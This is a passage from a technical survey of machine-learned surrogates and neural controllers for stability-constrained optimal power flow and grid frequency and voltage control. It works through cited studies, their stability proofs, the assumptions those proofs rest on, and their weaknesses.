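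The risk is greater than for a randomly chosen point because the search favours dispatches whose damping the surrogate overestimates. Suppose ten equally cheap dispatches each have a true damping of 4.5%, and the prediction errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and +1 percentage points. Each dispatch then has a 25% chance of passing with a predicted damping of 5% or more. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and the optimiser needs only one. If the surrogate underestimates a dispatch's damping, the optimiser may leave that dispatch out, at some extra cost. A more thorough solver increases the risk because it searches more candidates.

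A solver's proof of optimality does not show that a learned surrogate is accurate. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026), which uses a network to predict steady-state voltages, states that its solutions are globally optimal only for the problem that contains the surrogate. The paper therefore recomputes the voltages with an AC power flow and reports a largest deviation below 1 volt.

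A margin removes the problem if the error bound is correct. In the example, requiring a predicted damping of 6% guarantees a true damping of at least 5%, but it may also exclude dispatches whose true damping is almost 7%. As with the measurement-based voltage method, the bound has to hold for every dispatch the optimiser can choose. Verification tools can bound the network's output over these dispatches, but they do not normally include the eigenvalue calculation that gives the true damping, so in practice the error bound usually comes from samples.

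The margin should also have a physical unit. An evaluator can compare a margin of one percentage point of damping with the known errors of the grid model. The margin of 8 in the 14-bus study is a difference between two neural network outputs, and retraining the neural network could change what a difference of 8 means.

### Training a dispatch network with a model of the generators

DynOPF-Net removes the solver from operation. In *Learning to Optimize Meets Neural-ODE*, Di Vito, Mohammadian and colleagues (2024) trained one network to predict the dispatch from the loads, and another for each generator to predict how its rotor moves under that dispatch. The generator networks are neural differential equations. Each takes the rotor's initial angle and speed, and the voltage magnitude and angle at the generator's terminals, and outputs a rate of change that a numerical routine integrates over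 time.

As in steady-state imitation, the loss adds weighted violations to the squared prediction error:

loss = ‖ŷ − y*‖² + Σ λⱼ · (violation of limit j)

where ŷ is the predicted dispatch and y* is the solver's steady-state optimum. The limits now also include a maximum rotor angle. After each pass through the data, every weight λⱼ increases in proportion to the remaining violation of its limit. A limit that the network keeps breaking therefore becomes steadily more expensive, and nobody has to fix its weight by hand, as in the nine-bus study.

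The researchers tested the method on grids with 9 and 57 buses, with loads within 20% of their nominal values. Three existing kinds of learned optimiser were trained only on steady-state limits, and 4% to 7% of their dispatches were unstable throughout training. DynOPF-Net's share of unstable dispatches fell to zero within 50 training passes, and its average stability violation on the test set was also zero. On the 57-bus grid, the cost of its dispatches differed from the steady-state optimum by 0.23%, compared with about 0.17% for the other methods. DynOPF-Net took 9 milliseconds to produce a dispatch.

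However, the violations are calculated from trajectories that the generator networks predict. In the one stable example with a reported error, the predicted trajectory differed from the numerical solution by about 5%. Training also adjusts the generator networks using the same loss, so it can reduce the stability penalty by lowering the predicted rotor angle without changing the real one. The loss also penalises departures from the generator equations, which discourages this but does not rule it out. Solving those equations numerically for the final dispatches would show whether they meet the stability limit. At the reported 0.135 seconds per generator, 1,000 dispatches of a nine-bus grid with three generators would take about seven minutes.

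The generator model is also very simple. It holds each generator's terminal voltage constant, so the rotors cannot influence one another and inter-area oscillations cannot occur. Each rotor starts at synchronous speed with its turbine power and electrical output in balance, and stays there unless disturbed. The paper specifies neither a fault nor a change in turbine power, so an evaluator cannot tell which disturbances the zero applies to.

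*Learning to Solve Differential Equation Constrained Optimization Problems* (Di Vito, Mohammadian and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general version of the method and openly states another assumption, that the decision network will make only small errors. The researchers train the dynamics network on decisions sampled within the permitted limits. If the decision network's outputs leave that range, no training data supports the predicted motion.

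### Predicting growth or decay with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a regression method that, unlike an ordinary neural network, gives a standard deviation with every prediction. The standard deviation is small near training points and grows with distance from them, so a constraint can include a larger margin where there is little data.

Di Vito, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Stability-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, used this method with the same generator model. They simulated each rotor's motion and fitted a curve to its angle:

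δ(t) ≈ α · e^(βt)

A negative β means that the motion dies away and a positive β means that it grows. The Gaussian process predicts β from the initial angle and speed and the terminal voltage. With a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the OPF solver must satisfy

μ + 1.645σ ≤ 0

for 95% confidence that β is not positive. A mean of −0.3 passes if σ is 0.1, because the sum is −0.14. It fails if σ is 0.2, because the sum is then +0.03.

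The paper defines ε as the accepted risk but sets it to 0.95 in the experiments. Taken literally, that value changes the 1.645 to −1.645, so the formula accepts dispatches whose predicted motion grows. The researchers probably meant 95% confidence, since they also call ε a confidence level, but anyone who reuses the formula should check the sign.

The tests used 1,000 load patterns for each of three grids, with every load between 50% and 150% of nominal. For each chosen dispatch, the generator equations were integrated numerically. On the 118-bus grid, the constraint reduced the share of unstable dispatches from 41.7% to 14.5%. It increased the cost by less than 1.3% on all three grids. Solving took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary optimal power flow (OPF).

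The remaining 14.5% can be consistent with 95% confidence because the constraint applies to each generator separately. If ten generators each had an independent 95% chance of staying stable, all ten would do so only about 60% of the time. Optimisation also favours points where the prediction is too optimistic, and the 95% does not account for this selection.

Adding the constraint to ordinary OPF changed the dispatch from stable to unstable for 3.5% of load patterns on the 118-bus grid. The figure rose to 12.0% when the researchers removed a random generator, shared its output among the others and recalculated the voltages before integrating. That is nearly a quarter of the load patterns whose ordinary OPF dispatch stayed stable after the outage. The constraint does not account for outages, and moving the system away from one boundary can bring it closer to another.

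The high starting figures are also suspect, because no operator could run a grid on which 40% of ordinary dispatches were unstable. On the 57-bus grid, 36.9% of dispatches were unstable in this study, compared with at most 7% for the learned optimisers in the DynOPF-Net study, which varied the loads much less. A large improvement may therefore partly reflect an unusually harsh test.

### Sampling near the boundary

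Garcia, LoGiudice and colleagues (2025), in *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF*, addressed surrogate error through the choice of training data. They removed the three largest units from a model of the Hawaiian grid with 37 buses and 44 generators. Frequency must stay above 58.5 Hz at every bus after the largest remaining generator trips. A neural network takes the active power of every generator and load and returns a number f between 0 (unstable) and 1 (stable). The optimiser must keep f at or above a threshold c.

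Their sampling method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random load pattern.
2. Search for a dispatch that respects the AC limits and minimises (f − 0.5)², which is where the current network is least certain.
3. Simulate the generator outage from that dispatch in PowerWorld, a commercial grid simulator.
4. Add the result to the training data and, after every 500 samples, retrain the network.

The first samples are scattered widely because the network's predictions are uncertain almost everywhere. Later samples cluster near the stability boundary. The procedure took about nine hours and used 15,000 samples.

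The researchers then optimised the dispatch for 1,000 new load patterns and simulated the outage again. The solver could handle 960 of these patterns at every threshold compared. Ordinary OPF gave an unstable dispatch for 12.8% of the 960. At c = 0.92, 0.8% were unstable and the cost was 10% higher. At c = 0.98, none were unstable, but the cost was about 37% higher. With no failures in 960 independent patterns, the true failure rate at c = 0.98 is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for loads drawn in the same way. A solution took 8 seconds on average and 26 at most, well within a five-minute cycle.

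For comparison, they trained the same network on 100,000 ordinary OPF solutions, each for a random load pattern. This surrogate did not improve stability, and at high thresholds it made the optimiser choose unstable dispatches more often. The generator that trips in the test is cheap and usually runs at full output in ordinary OPF, so the samples contained little information about the lower outputs that the constraint leads the optimiser to choose.

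The optimiser's main remedy was to turn down the generator whose loss the system had to survive, in the most extreme case from 87 MW to its minimum of 20 MW. Other generators then have to make up the difference, and losing one of them may become more dangerous than losing the original unit. The study covers only one outage, so it cannot rule this out. An evaluator should simulate the loss of every large unit at the new dispatch.

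The simulator's turbine limits mattered as much as the network. Many standard test models let turbines respond far beyond their rated capacity, so the frequency after an outage hardly depends on how much each generator was producing. An evaluator using those settings could wrongly conclude that the dispatch makes little difference to frequency. Garcia and colleagues limited the turbines to their capacity.

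An operator may also prefer a less accurate surrogate because of how it affects prices. When a surrogate takes each generator's output as an input, the stability constraint can lead to different prices for two generators at the same bus, which electricity markets do not readily accept. Networks that used only the net power at each bus avoided this, but at best they left 4.6% of dispatches unstable, or 2.6% when the total reserve was added as an input.

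### Simpler constraints and independent checks

Some researchers restrict the form of the surrogate so that the solver can handle it more easily. The output of an input-convex neural network is a convex function of its inputs, so the points where the output stays below a limit form a convex region, which linear constraints can describe without binary variables. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (2026) applies this to 24-hour unit commitment, which decides which generators to switch on. With the linear version, solving took about as long as without any stability constraint, and a separate eigenvalue calculation confirmed a substantial improvement in stability. A version that required the output to stay above a limit was only about 90% accurate and sometimes found no solution within an hour, probably because the stable region does not have the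 shape this version assumes.

Bellizio and colleagues instead learned a Lyapunov function and used its region of attraction to limit how far each generator's output may change after a fault. On a nine-bus grid with wind farms and electric vehicles, this produced half as many unstable cases as curtailing wind in advance. But separate upper and lower limits form a box, and a box fitted to an elongated region either leaves out stable states or includes unstable ones.

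The four main approaches differ considerably in what their results rest on.

| Approach | Test grid | Failing dispatches, without → with dynamic limit | Check on the chosen dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned boundary, Murzakhanov and colleagues | 14 buses | 64.8% → 47.2%, or 0% with a margin of 8 | Power flow and eigenvalues, as for the training labels |
| DynOPF-Net, Di Vito and colleagues | 9 and 57 buses | 4–7% → 0% | The method's own predicted trajectories |
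| Gaussian process, Di Vito and colleagues | 39 buses | 54.9% → 16.6% | Numerical solution of the training equations |
| Same | 57 buses | 36.9% → 9.9% | Same |
| Same | 118 buses | 41.7% → 14.5% | Same |
| Same, after a generator outage | 118 buses | 49.4% → 33.0% | Same |
| Boundary sampling, Garcia and colleagues | 37 buses | 12.8% → 0% | PowerWorld, which also produced the training data |

None of these studies checked its dispatches in a simulator independent of the one that produced the training data. Repeating the original simulation exposes errors in the surrogate, but finding errors in the simulation itself requires a different model, such as one with more detailed generators and converters.

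Operators can also re-simulate dispatches in daily operation. The Gaussian-process study proposes solving the ordinary OPF first and using the constrained version only if a simulation shows that the dispatch is unstable. This would have given a stable dispatch for 89% of load patterns on the 118-bus grid, compared with 85.5% for the constrained version alone. For the other 11%, the operator would need another remedy, such as starting an extra generator. Failed dispatches are valuable training data because they show where the optimiser exploits errors in the surrogate. After retraining, the optimiser will exploit different errors, so the evaluator needs new load patterns to measure the failure rate.

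### Setpoint updates as a feedback loop

The four main studies evaluate each dispatch separately. In operation, an optimiser issues dispatches one after another, and its next inputs may depend on how its last setpoints affected the grid. If they do, the optimiser and the grid form a feedback loop, even when the optimiser acts only every few minutes.

Suppose a voltage differs from its target by e. The optimiser changes a setpoint by −k·e, and each unit of change in the setpoint moves the voltage by g. The error after the update is

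e_new = e − g·k·e = (1 − gk)·e

The loop is stable only if gk lies between 0 and 2. With gk = 0.5, each update halves the error, so 0.02 per unit becomes 0.01 and then 0.005. With gk = 2.2, each update multiplies the error by −1.2, so it alternates in sign and grows by 20% a step, from 0.02 to −0.024 and then 0.029. If the permitted band were ±0.05, a check of each operating point would find no violation until the sixth of these updates.

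The value of g depends on the state of the grid. If a line outage makes a voltage 2.5 times as sensitive, a loop well within the stable range, with a gk of 0.9, moves to 2.25 and becomes unstable. In a learned optimiser, k is the slope of the output with respect to the input, and it can vary between operating points.

Delayed measurements narrow the stable range. If each correction uses the error from one update earlier, the loop is stable only for gk below 1. At gk = 1.5, the error would grow by about 22% a step with this delay, whereas it would halve at each step with current measurements.

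Several loops can also be unstable together even if each is stable alone. For example, two neighbouring inverters with gk = 1.2 would each, if operating alone, reduce their voltage error to a fifth of its size at every update. But if each also moves the other's voltage by 90% as much as its own, an error that both share is multiplied by 1 − 1.2 × 1.9 = −1.28 at every update and grows. For larger systems, g and k become matrices G and K, and all eigenvalues of I − GK must have a magnitude below 1.

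An optimiser that receives only a weather-based load forecast does not form such a loop. It can form one if customers respond to the prices it sets, because the next load then depends on the last dispatch. To estimate the gain, an evaluator can shift one measured input slightly, record how the setpoints change, and calculate how the grid's response to the new setpoints would change that measurement. The evaluator has to repeat this for weak grids and unusual loads, where gk is likely to be largest.

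### Ramp limits and separation of timescales

The formula for the error assumes that the grid has settled before the next update, which engineers call separation of timescales. In the earlier example, where the generator's swings decay at a rate of 0.125 per second, a swing takes about 37 seconds to shrink to 1% of its initial size. Updates every five minutes leave ample time for this. With updates every 10 seconds, 29% of the swing from one update remains when the next arrives, and a series of equal, badly timed steps could build up a swing 1.4 times as large as one caused by a single step.

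A learned optimiser can also conflict with slower equipment. Transformers that adjust their ratio in steps typically wait tens of seconds before acting. An optimiser that updates every 10 seconds may correct a voltage just before a transformer does the same, and both then have to reverse. The evaluator should compare the optimiser's update interval with the response time of every control that acts on the same quantity.

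Ramp limits restrict how fast a setpoint may move. For a generator with a maximum rate R and an update interval Δt, the optimiser must satisfy

|u_new − u_now| ≤ R · Δt

where u_now should be the measured output, since the generator may not have reached its previous setpoint. At 5 MW per minute, a generator can move 25 MW in five minutes. An optimiser without this limit might request 100 MW and assume in its next calculation that the generator has delivered it.

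Total output can fall short even when every generator respects its own ramp limit. Suppose generator A has to raise its output by 100 MW at 20 MW per minute, while generator B has to lower its output by 100 MW at 50 MW per minute. After two minutes B has finished but A has risen by only 40 MW, so other generators have to supply the missing 60 MW. Slowing B to A's rate removes the gap. A limit on the combined change in output from many plants is also useful, as the simultaneous cuts in renewable output before the Iberian blackout showed.

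Ramping also reduces the swing that a new setpoint causes. If the ramp spreads a change evenly over T seconds, the oscillation left at the end is at most 2/(ωT) of the change, where ω is the oscillation's frequency in radians per second and damping is neglected. Over 10 seconds, this is under 3% for a rotor swinging at 1.2 Hz but up to 16% for an inter-area oscillation at 0.2 Hz, so a ramp that is gentle for a single generator may still be abrupt for the grid as a whole.

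Even a very slow ramp is unsafe if it passes through unstable operating points. The stable region need not be convex, so a straight path between two stable dispatches can leave it. Switching makes this especially likely. If an agent replaces one power line with another and opens the old line before closing the new one, the grid briefly runs without either. The evaluator should therefore check the stability property at several points along each large move and in every intermediate state of a switching sequence.

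## Designing learned controllers with built-in stability guarantees

A learned controller in the inverter that connects a battery or solar plant to the grid acts too fast for anyone to check each command. An engineer can instead choose a neural network structure that keeps the grid model stable whatever weights training produces, so the stability guarantee still holds after retraining.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) designed a learned controller with a built-in stability guarantee for the first seconds after a power imbalance. Synchronous generators change their power roughly in proportion to the frequency deviation, a response called droop control. Inverters usually copy this linear response, but their electronics can follow almost any curve, so the researchers trained one small neural network per inverter. Each network takes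 only the frequency at that inverter's bus as input and outputs a change in power.

### Why an increasing response is stable

Let ωᵢ be the frequency deviation at bus i, and uᵢ(ωᵢ) the extra power that the inverter there absorbs (a negative value means that it delivers power). The swing equation gains one term:

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ)

Here Mᵢ is the inertia, pᵢ the net power fed in at the bus, Dᵢ the natural damping and Bᵢⱼ the strength of the line between buses i and j. At the operating point, all buses share a frequency deviation ω*, and the angle difference across each line is δ*ᵢⱼ. As for the single generator, the Lyapunov function is kinetic plus potential energy:

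V = ½ Σ Mᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² + Σ Bᵢⱼ [cos δ*ᵢⱼ − cos δᵢⱼ − (δᵢⱼ − δ*ᵢⱼ) sin δ*ᵢⱼ]

The first sum runs over buses and the second over lines. To find how V changes, one subtracts the swing equation at the operating point from the general one, multiplies by ωᵢ − ω* and adds up over all buses. The result is the rate of change of kinetic energy. It contains a term for each line that exactly offsets the change in that line's potential energy, because a lossless line only passes energy between rotors. What remains is

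dV/dt = −Σ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² − Σ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))

If uᵢ increases with frequency, the two factors in the second sum always have the same sign, so dV/dt is at most zero. This condition on uᵢ does not depend on the inertia or the line data, so it stays the same when machines switch off or lines change.

If the curve also passes through zero, the inverter does nothing at nominal frequency. When generation and load balance, ω* is then zero, and it would be enough for u to have the same sign as ω. A lasting imbalance shifts ω*, and matching signs are no longer enough. Suppose an inverter's absorption rises up to a deviation of 0.1 Hz and then falls, while staying positive. If the grid settles at 0.15 Hz above nominal, the inverter acts as negative damping, because a slight further rise in frequency makes it absorb less power and the rotors speed up more.

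The Lyapunov function V can stop decreasing when all rotors briefly turn at the same speed but their angles are still displaced from equilibrium. Cui and colleagues add a small term to V so that it keeps decreasing at these moments, which lets them prove that deviations decay exponentially.

They also state that every starting state with less than 90 degrees across each line returns to the operating point. This claim is too strong, because a state can start inside that range and leave it. In the earlier single-generator example, a rotor passing through 30 degrees at 3 Hz above synchronous speed has about four times the energy it needs to cross the rim at 150 degrees. Natural damping and an inverter limited to 0.1 per unit would remove only about a tenth of its energy on the way. The argument is sound for states whose V is below the lowest value V takes where any line reaches 90 degrees. In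 the example, that covers rotors up to about 1 Hz above synchronous speed. The experiments started at most 0.15 Hz from the operating point, so the error doesn't affect them, but it matters for a severe fault.

### Writing the condition into the network

For positive deviations, the network computes

f(ω) = q₁ max(0, ω − b₁) + q₂ max(0, ω − b₂) + … , with 0 = b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ …

Each term is a ReLU that switches on at its own threshold. Between neighbouring thresholds the curve is a straight line whose slope is the sum of the active weights. The curve therefore never falls if each of these sums (q₁, q₁ + q₂, q₁ + q₂ + q₃, ...) is at least zero. Training adjusts the slopes directly, for instance as squares of free parameters, and calculates the weights from them.

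With thresholds at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 Hz and slopes of 2, 0.5 and 3, the weights are 2, −1.5 and 2.5. At 0.3 Hz the output is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The second weight is negative, but the curve still rises everywhere because all three slopes are positive. A mirrored set of ReLUs covers negative deviations, and clipping the output at the inverter's limits only adds flat sections. With enough ReLUs, the network can approximate any smooth increasing curve through zero as closely as desired.

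An evaluator can check such a controller by listing its slopes, of which there are only a few dozen.

### Experiments on the New England grid

Cui and colleagues tested their controllers on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. They trained the controllers on the simple swing equation but tested them in a more detailed simulation that included sixth-order generator models, turbine governors and the circuits inverters use to measure frequency. The objective was to minimise the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus a small weight times the mean square of the inverter's power.

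| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Increasing network, trained through the simulated equations | Stable; lowest average cost |
| Same network form, trained by a standard policy-gradient method | Stable; the first controller's cost was 5.4% lower |
| Droop with optimised slopes | Stable; the first controller's cost was 11.4% lower |
| Unrestricted network | Training cost converged, but large oscillations followed in the test |

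The unrestricted network's instability did not show up during training. Cui and colleagues explain that training can check only a finite number of trajectories. Their training trajectories also lasted only two seconds each, so a slowly growing oscillation would have added little to the training objective. They show only one such network, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often unrestricted training produces an unstable controller.

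The 11.4% figure also depends on how heavily control effort is weighted. After a sudden load increase, the largest frequency deviation was similar under the learned controller and droop, but the learned controller used much less power, so its advantage there was mainly lower effort. Droop with a positive slope is an increasing curve through zero, so the same proof covers it. An operator who chooses droop for its simplicity keeps the same guarantee but gives up some performance.

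The guarantee also does not limit how far the frequency falls. An inverter that never responds satisfies the condition, since a flat curve does not decrease. Simulation is still needed to check whether frequency stays above 49.5 Hz after the loss of a generator.

### Returning to nominal frequency

With droop or any other curve of frequency alone, inverters help only while a deviation remains, so a lasting loss of generation leaves the frequency below nominal. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, added integral action, which accumulates the deviation over time. Each device delivers a power uᵢ(sᵢ), where uᵢ is again an increasing network and sᵢ follows

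dsᵢ/dt = −2πf₀ωᵢ − ζᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ(cᵢ − cⱼ)

f₀ is the nominal frequency, and ωᵢ is the deviation as a fraction of it. The marginal cost cᵢ is what one more unit of power from device i would cost, Qᵢⱼ is positive for devices that communicate, and ζᵢ is a scaling factor that comes from the cost functions. At rest every dsᵢ/dt is zero. Dividing each equation by its ζᵢ and adding them up cancels the cost differences in pairs, which leaves only a frequency deviation of zero. The marginal costs must then be equal as well, so the devices share the work at the lowest total cost. The Lyapunov function gains a term for s, and the increasing curve again keeps its derivative at or below zero.

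Jiang and colleagues tested their controller on the 39-bus grid by raising demand by 300 MW at each of three buses. The frequency dipped less than it did without additional control and then returned to nominal, and the marginal costs converged. The case without additional control was their only comparison. A conventional linear integral controller would also restore the frequency, so the test doesn't show what learning contributed.

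Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, supply a comparison of that kind. They object that earlier work assumed an increasing curve without explaining where the requirement comes from. In their derivation, grid and controller together solve an optimisation problem, and the curve is a change of variables that leaves the solution in place as long as it is strictly increasing. On the 39-bus grid, with one pattern of load increases, the learned curve performed better than a linear one on all three measures:

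- The frequency settled in 4.38 seconds instead of 7.07.
- The largest deviation was 0.168 instead of 0.180.
- The control cost was 123.3 instead of 133.8.

The speed gain is large, while the other two are about 6% and 8%. Yu and colleagues don't report tuning the linear controller, whereas Cui and colleagues optimised theirs, so part of the difference may come from an untuned baseline. Yu and colleagues' controller also needs values for inertia and damping to infer the size of the disturbance from the rotors' acceleration. Errors in those values could weaken the stability guarantee, which doesn't depend on them for the simpler frequency curve.

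The damping in these tests is doubtful. The data set contained no frequency sensitivities, so Jiang and colleagues set the sensitivity at each load bus to 100 per unit on a 100 MVA base. Yu and colleagues use the same value. A 1% fall in frequency then reduces demand by 100 MW at each of 29 buses, or 2,900 MW in total, which is nearly half of this grid's load of roughly 6,100 MW. Real loads typically fall by 1% to 2% for the same drop in frequency. Such strong damping makes almost any controller look stable, so an evaluator should repeat the tests with realistic values.

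### Voltage control

On distribution feeders, inverters hold the voltage by changing their reactive power, which must decrease as the voltage rises. The slope of this response must be limited here too. Rotor inertia smooths the frequency, but voltage responds almost at once, so too strong a correction overshoots, as with the setpoint updates whose gain exceeded 2. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) therefore limited the slopes of its neural controllers. A controller trained without this limit produced very large oscillations, even though it performed well on its training objective.

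*NEO-Grid* (2025) learns the standard piecewise linear voltage curves for inverters and limits their slopes so that slope times grid sensitivity, measured by a matrix norm, stays below 1. This condition comes from a linear model of the grid, and *NEO-Grid* applies it to a neural model on the grounds that both only approximate the real power flow. That is a reasonable design rule, but proving that the real feeder is stable would also require a bound on the approximation error.

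In these designs each inverter has to satisfy the condition alone. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, require it only of the group. For any two voltage patterns v and v′, the responses φ must satisfy

Σ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ≤ 0

One inverter may then respond in the "wrong" direction if others compensate. The response is the negative gradient of an input-convex network g trained on the voltages. This enforces the inequality, because the gradient of a convex function always satisfies it. Inverters that can communicate share a network, and isolated ones each have their own.

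At each update, an inverter moves its reactive power a fraction ε of the way towards the target. The proof requires

ε < min{1, 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²)}

where L is the response's steepest slope and ‖X‖ the grid's sensitivity. If L‖X‖ is 3, ε must be below 0.2. For a single bus with a linear response, the exact limit is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5, so the bound is cautious. If a line outage doubles the sensitivity, the proven limit falls to 0.054 and the exact one to 0.29.

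Clipping can violate the stability condition when inverters respond to several voltages, a problem that single-input curves don't have. Suppose two inverters respond with −v₁ − 0.9v₂ and −0.9v₁ − v₂. Together they satisfy the inequality. Once the second reaches its limit, its response stops changing. If v₁ then rises by 1 and v₂ falls by 2, the first inverter's response rises by 0.8 and the sum in the inequality is +0.8, which violates the condition. Yuan and colleagues clip the outputs in practice but acknowledge that their analysis omits this step. The loop may remain stable, but their proof doesn't cover it when an inverter is at its limit.

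One study simulated 13 solar plants on a 49-bus model of a university microgrid, using the full nonlinear power flow, and reported that communication improved performance.

### Imitating an optimal controller in a microgrid

A microgrid with little inertia leaves only a second or two to respond to a disturbance. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that slows wind turbines slightly after a disturbance and feeds the released kinetic energy into the grid. An offline optimiser, given the disturbance, first computes the smallest support that keeps frequency above the limit. A neural network then learns to produce the same commands from four measurements: generator speed, engine power, valve position and wind-turbine speed.

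With several inputs, an increasing curve no longer guarantees stability. The researchers instead look for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where x holds the four deviations, and require it to fall at every time step. The network's nonlinearity complicates this, but its activation functions have known bounds. For example, tanh(v) always equals g·v for some g between 0 and 1, so it is enough to prove stability for every g in that range.

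In a one-variable example, the deviation follows x_new = 0.95x − k·tanh(x). Writing g for tanh(x)/x, which lies between 0 and 1, gives x_new = (0.95 − kg)x. The deviation shrinks for every g in that range if k is at least zero and below 1.95. Because the range includes g = 0, where the controller has no effect, this version also requires the system to be stable without the controller. With many neurons, the same argument becomes a matrix inequality. Training alternates between imitating the optimiser and moving the weights towards values that satisfy the inequality. It stops once the gap between the weights and those values is small, so the final weights may not satisfy the inequality, and an evaluator should solve it again with them.

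Kamal and colleagues first tried a linear controller. When trained on a single disturbance without a stability condition, it kept the frequency above the limit at the first dip but then diverged. Adding a stability condition prevented the divergence, but the linear controller could not reproduce the optimiser's commands across disturbances of different sizes, whereas the neural network could.

The final test was an electromagnetic-transient simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. After a 0.75 MW disturbance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller, but with the controller it fell only to about 59.5 Hz, the chosen limit. Two controllers in different locations also kept both generators within the limit without communicating, although the proof covers only one generator and one turbine at a time.

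The proof covers the return to the operating point but not the depth of the dip, so the "performance guarantee" in the title goes further than what is proved. On the simplified model, imitation errors caused some dips slightly below 59.5 Hz. The researchers suggest training with a stricter limit to allow for these errors. They also added a deadband that sets small commands to zero, because the network never outputs exactly zero at rest. The deadband caused a visible jump in turbine power in the simulation, and the stability condition doesn't include the deadband.

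### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | Cui and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line losses | None | None | None | No network in the model | Neglected |
| Angle across a line | Below 90° | Below 90° | Any, since flows are linear | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Delay | None | None | None | None | Only as a bounded error |
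| Sampling | Continuous action | Continuous action | Continuous action | Fixed time steps | Fixed steps, limited ε |
| Output limits | Allowed | Excluded, since the curve must keep rising | Excluded, for the same reason | Not in the proof | Clipping not in the proof |
| Model order | Two variables per bus | Two per generator, plus the integral | Two per bus, plus controller variables | Four in total | Voltages respond at once |

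Neglecting line losses is usually a small error because transmission lines have low resistance. With resistance, however, the line terms in dV/dt no longer cancel exactly, and the proof has no margin for the remainder. Output limits matter for integral action because, if the devices cannot deliver the missing power, no operating point at nominal frequency exists and s keeps growing.

Delay deserves a test, because every inverter needs time to measure the frequency and change its output. Take the simplest stable loop, dx/dt = −10x. With V = x², dV/dt = −20x², so the loop is stable, and it would be with any positive gain. If the controller acts on a measurement that is T seconds old, the loop becomes

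dx/dt = −10x(t − T)

and dV/dt = −20·x(t)·x(t − T), which is positive whenever x has changed sign in the meantime. At the edge of stability the loop oscillates steadily. Inserting x = sin(Ωt) gives Ω cos(Ωt) = −10 sin(Ωt − ΩT), which holds for Ω = 10 and ΩT = π/2. The limit is therefore T = π/20, or 0.157 seconds. At a delay of 0.2 seconds, the oscillation has a period of 0.75 seconds and grows by about 90% per cycle. A controller with a valid proof for the loop without delay would fail.

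The gain of 10 is realistic for a small grid. It results from an inertia constant of 1 second, as in Kamal and colleagues' diesel generators, and inverters that absorb the grid's full rated power when frequency deviates by 5%. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the gain is 2.5 and the delay limit is 0.63 seconds. The proof for the increasing curve holds for any inertia, but the loop tolerates less delay as inertia falls.

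The same proof sets no upper limit on the slope, so training may produce a section steep enough for even a short delay to destabilise the loop. In this simple model, the steepest slope times the longest delay, divided by the lowest inertia, must stay below π/2. Infrequent sampling can also destabilise the loop. If the controller holds its command for h seconds between updates, each update multiplies x by 1 − 10h, and the loop is unstable for h above 0.2 seconds. Cui and colleagues' controller stayed stable in their detailed simulation, which includes some measurement lag, but they don't report the longest delay it would tolerate.

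Yuan and colleagues treat delay as one of several errors and prove that bounded errors cause bounded deviations. Because each inverter's reactive power is limited, this result rules out deviations that grow without limit, but it still allows a lasting oscillation.

### The price of the restriction

A controller whose output must be an increasing function of local frequency cannot respond to the rate of change of frequency, as a controller that imitates inertia does, or take account of past measurements or conditions elsewhere in the grid. In voltage control, Yuan and colleagues suspect that the requirement on each bus may be the main source of unnecessary caution, particularly if the operator wants to reduce line losses rather than voltage deviations. Their group condition and the microgrid's matrix inequality both allow more freedom but require more knowledge of the grid.

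The usual reply is that the restriction also makes training easier, because the search covers fewer and better-behaved controllers. Cui and colleagues' training curves support this: the restricted network's training loss converged much faster than the unrestricted network's, and to a lower value. But the two networks also differed in architecture and activation function, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. Cui and colleagues also cut training time from 4,206 to 1,080 seconds, but this is not evidence that the restriction helps, because both networks in that comparison were restricted and only the training method differed.

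Enforcing the restriction through the matrix inequality adds an optimisation to each round of training. Engineers can avoid this by training without the restriction and then searching for a certificate, or by adding a safety filter. None of these studies isolated the restriction's effect on performance, which would require training the same architecture many times with and without it, discarding the unstable results and comparing the rest under realistic damping and delay.

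## Proving stability and safety of a controller after training

After training a controller without built-in restrictions, an engineer can freeze its weights and look for a proof of stability or safety. Substituting the controller u = π(x) into the grid's equations gives dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), a system with no free control inputs. A Lyapunov function for this system proves that the state returns to its operating point. A reachable set shows how far the state can stray within a given time.

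### Learning a Lyapunov function from counterexamples

Nobody knows in advance which function will work for a neural controller, so researchers train a second neural network, V(x), to serve as one. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train V on sampled states so that it is positive away from the operating point and decreases along the motion, which means ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.
2. Have a checker search the whole region for a state that violates either condition.
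3. If the checker finds one, add it and some neighbouring states to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the checker proves that no such state exists.

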